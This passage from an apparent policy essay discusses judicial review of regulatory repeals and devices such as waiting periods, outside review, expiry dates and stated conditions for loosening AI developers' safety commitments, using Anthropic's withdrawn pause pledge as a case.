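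The difficulty of repealing a rule in practice depends on the courts. Wiseman and Wright (2020), in *Chevron, State Farm, and the Impact of Judicial Doctrine on Bureaucratic Policymaking*, examined five attempts by the first Trump administration to undo earlier policies. In one, the Interior Department had spent five years writing a rule on how to value oil, gas and coal from public land. The rule would have raised royalties by at least $71.9 million, but new officials repealed it within months. A judge appointed by President George H.W. Bush threw out the repeal because the department had contradicted its earlier findings without explaining why. Judges also blocked early cuts to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, a 20-month delay to a rule on chemical accidents, and a gas pipeline through national forests. In the fifth case, the Federal Communications Commission largely succeeded in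 repealing its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic, though it had to reconsider some points and lost one outright.

Wiseman and Wright conclude that *State Farm* makes regulation hard to roll back. Their evidence is case studies, and they admit that these involve unusual mistakes by an impatient administration that had lost many experienced officials. Most of the agencies that lost had given thin explanations or none. The cases show that courts reject careless repeals, but not that a careful one would fail. A competent agency shouldn't be afraid to adopt a rule merely because it would have to explain a repeal.

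The chemical-accident rule also suggests that difficulty of repeal can encourage adoption rather than deter it. The Environmental Protection Agency issued the rule in January 2017, just before President Obama left office. Departing officials have a reason to hurry if they believe their successors will struggle to undo a rule, because they gain a lasting policy and someone else has to live with its mistakes. Company leaders are less likely to have this incentive because they usually expect to live with their commitments for years.

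### How unequal review can favour doing nothing

An agency has a reason to prefer choices that it doesn't expect to be sued over. Melissa Wasserman developed this idea in "Deference Asymmetries" (2015), which Wagner summarises in *Assessing Asymmetries*. In some benefit programmes, people can appeal when the agency rejects their claims, but nobody can appeal when it wrongly approves one, so the agency may approve too many. Wasserman found similar imbalances in patents and in environmental standards, where companies can usually get to court more easily than the public can.

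The idea exposes a flaw in applying strict review only when safety rules are loosened. Courts seldom review inaction closely, so if they made a rule very difficult to repeal, an agency's safest course would be never to adopt it. Stricter review of inaction would reduce that incentive, which is another reason to treat action and inaction alike, as Walters argues. The EU code's minimum standard for safety frameworks similarly stops developers that sign the code from avoiding scrutiny by promising very little.

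Wagner qualifies her argument by noting that Congress sometimes wants an imbalance, as in pesticide law, which courts have read as favouring regulation. She adds that researchers know little about how much agencies respond to the risk of losing in court. She thinks an agency will probably make a change the president asks for, whatever the risk. It is therefore plausible that strict review deters agencies, but nobody has measured the effect well.

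### Ways to keep loosening possible

A body can protect its rules against bad changes without making good changes impossible. Five devices do this in different ways.

| Device | If the promise is bad | If the promise is sound but costly |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The developer can still drop it | Critics can object before the change |
| Waiting period | The developer bears it for a few more months | Weakening it just before a launch gains nothing |
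| Outside review of weakening | The outcome depends on the reviewer's judgment | The developer has to convince someone else |
| Expiry date | It lapses | It may lapse too |
| Conditions written at adoption | The developer can leave if it foresaw the problem | The developer has to show that a condition holds |

Advance notice mainly helps people who would otherwise learn of a change too late to object, but it won't stop a company that has already decided to make the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for version 3.0 for about a year, so publishing a draft two months early would have added little delay.

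A waiting period works best against decisions made under pressure. A developer racing a rival to release a model gains little from a weaker commitment that takes effect in six months. The wait also deters few promises, because it adds little to the harm a bad one does. If a bad promise does 10 units of harm spread evenly over ten years, six more months add only 0.5. Karnofsky might still object, since he believed the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work every day and wished that the change had come sooner. A safeguard that turns out to be dangerous in itself would need an emergency exception to the wait.

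Outside review addresses the developer's conflict of interest, which the other devices mostly do not. Requiring it only for changes that weaken a commitment limits the burden and lets a developer strengthen a commitment at once. But if the reviewer nearly always refused, the result would match the strict row of the model, and developers would promise less. One compromise is to publish the reviewer's opinion without making it binding. The developer could then still drop a bad promise, but it would have to explain why it disagreed with the reviewer. As with nuclear emergency plans, someone must also check which changes count as weakening.

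An independent reviewer may be hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety groups and could become major donors to them, so the people who know most about the subject may not look independent.

An expiry date removes most of a company's fear of being stuck with a commitment, and it suits promises about technology that nobody understands yet. But it also lets the company loosen the commitment by doing nothing. If Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had run for two years, it would have lapsed in September 2025, possibly without any explanation, five months before the company actually withdrew it. Requiring the company to give reasons for not renewing would fix this. Even then, an expiry date is a bad choice for a safeguard meant for models that may arrive after the date has passed.

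When an agency adopts a rule, it can state what would justify changing it later. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, Wansley proposes that when an agency issues a rule, it should commit to adopting a stricter version once someone credibly shows that its benefits justify its costs. The same method could work for loosening. An agency could cap a solvent at 10 parts per million and state that it will raise the cap to 20 if two large studies find no liver damage at that level. The agency would then have less reason to fear being stuck with the lower cap, and workers would know that cost alone was not enough to raise it.

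Such conditions cover only the problems that the people who write them foresee. Even a condition written for a foreseen problem may not help. Anthropic's old policy already had an exception for reckless rivals, and Karnofsky considered keeping the policy until the company needed to use that exception. He decided against waiting partly because he expected that using the exception would cause no public alarm and would teach other developers that they could scrap commitments that became inconvenient. A condition that requires the company to announce a danger is hard to use if the evidence is too weak to persuade anyone else. A condition that depends on a result outsiders can check, such as the two liver studies, avoids that problem, but AI developers have few tests that give such clear answers.
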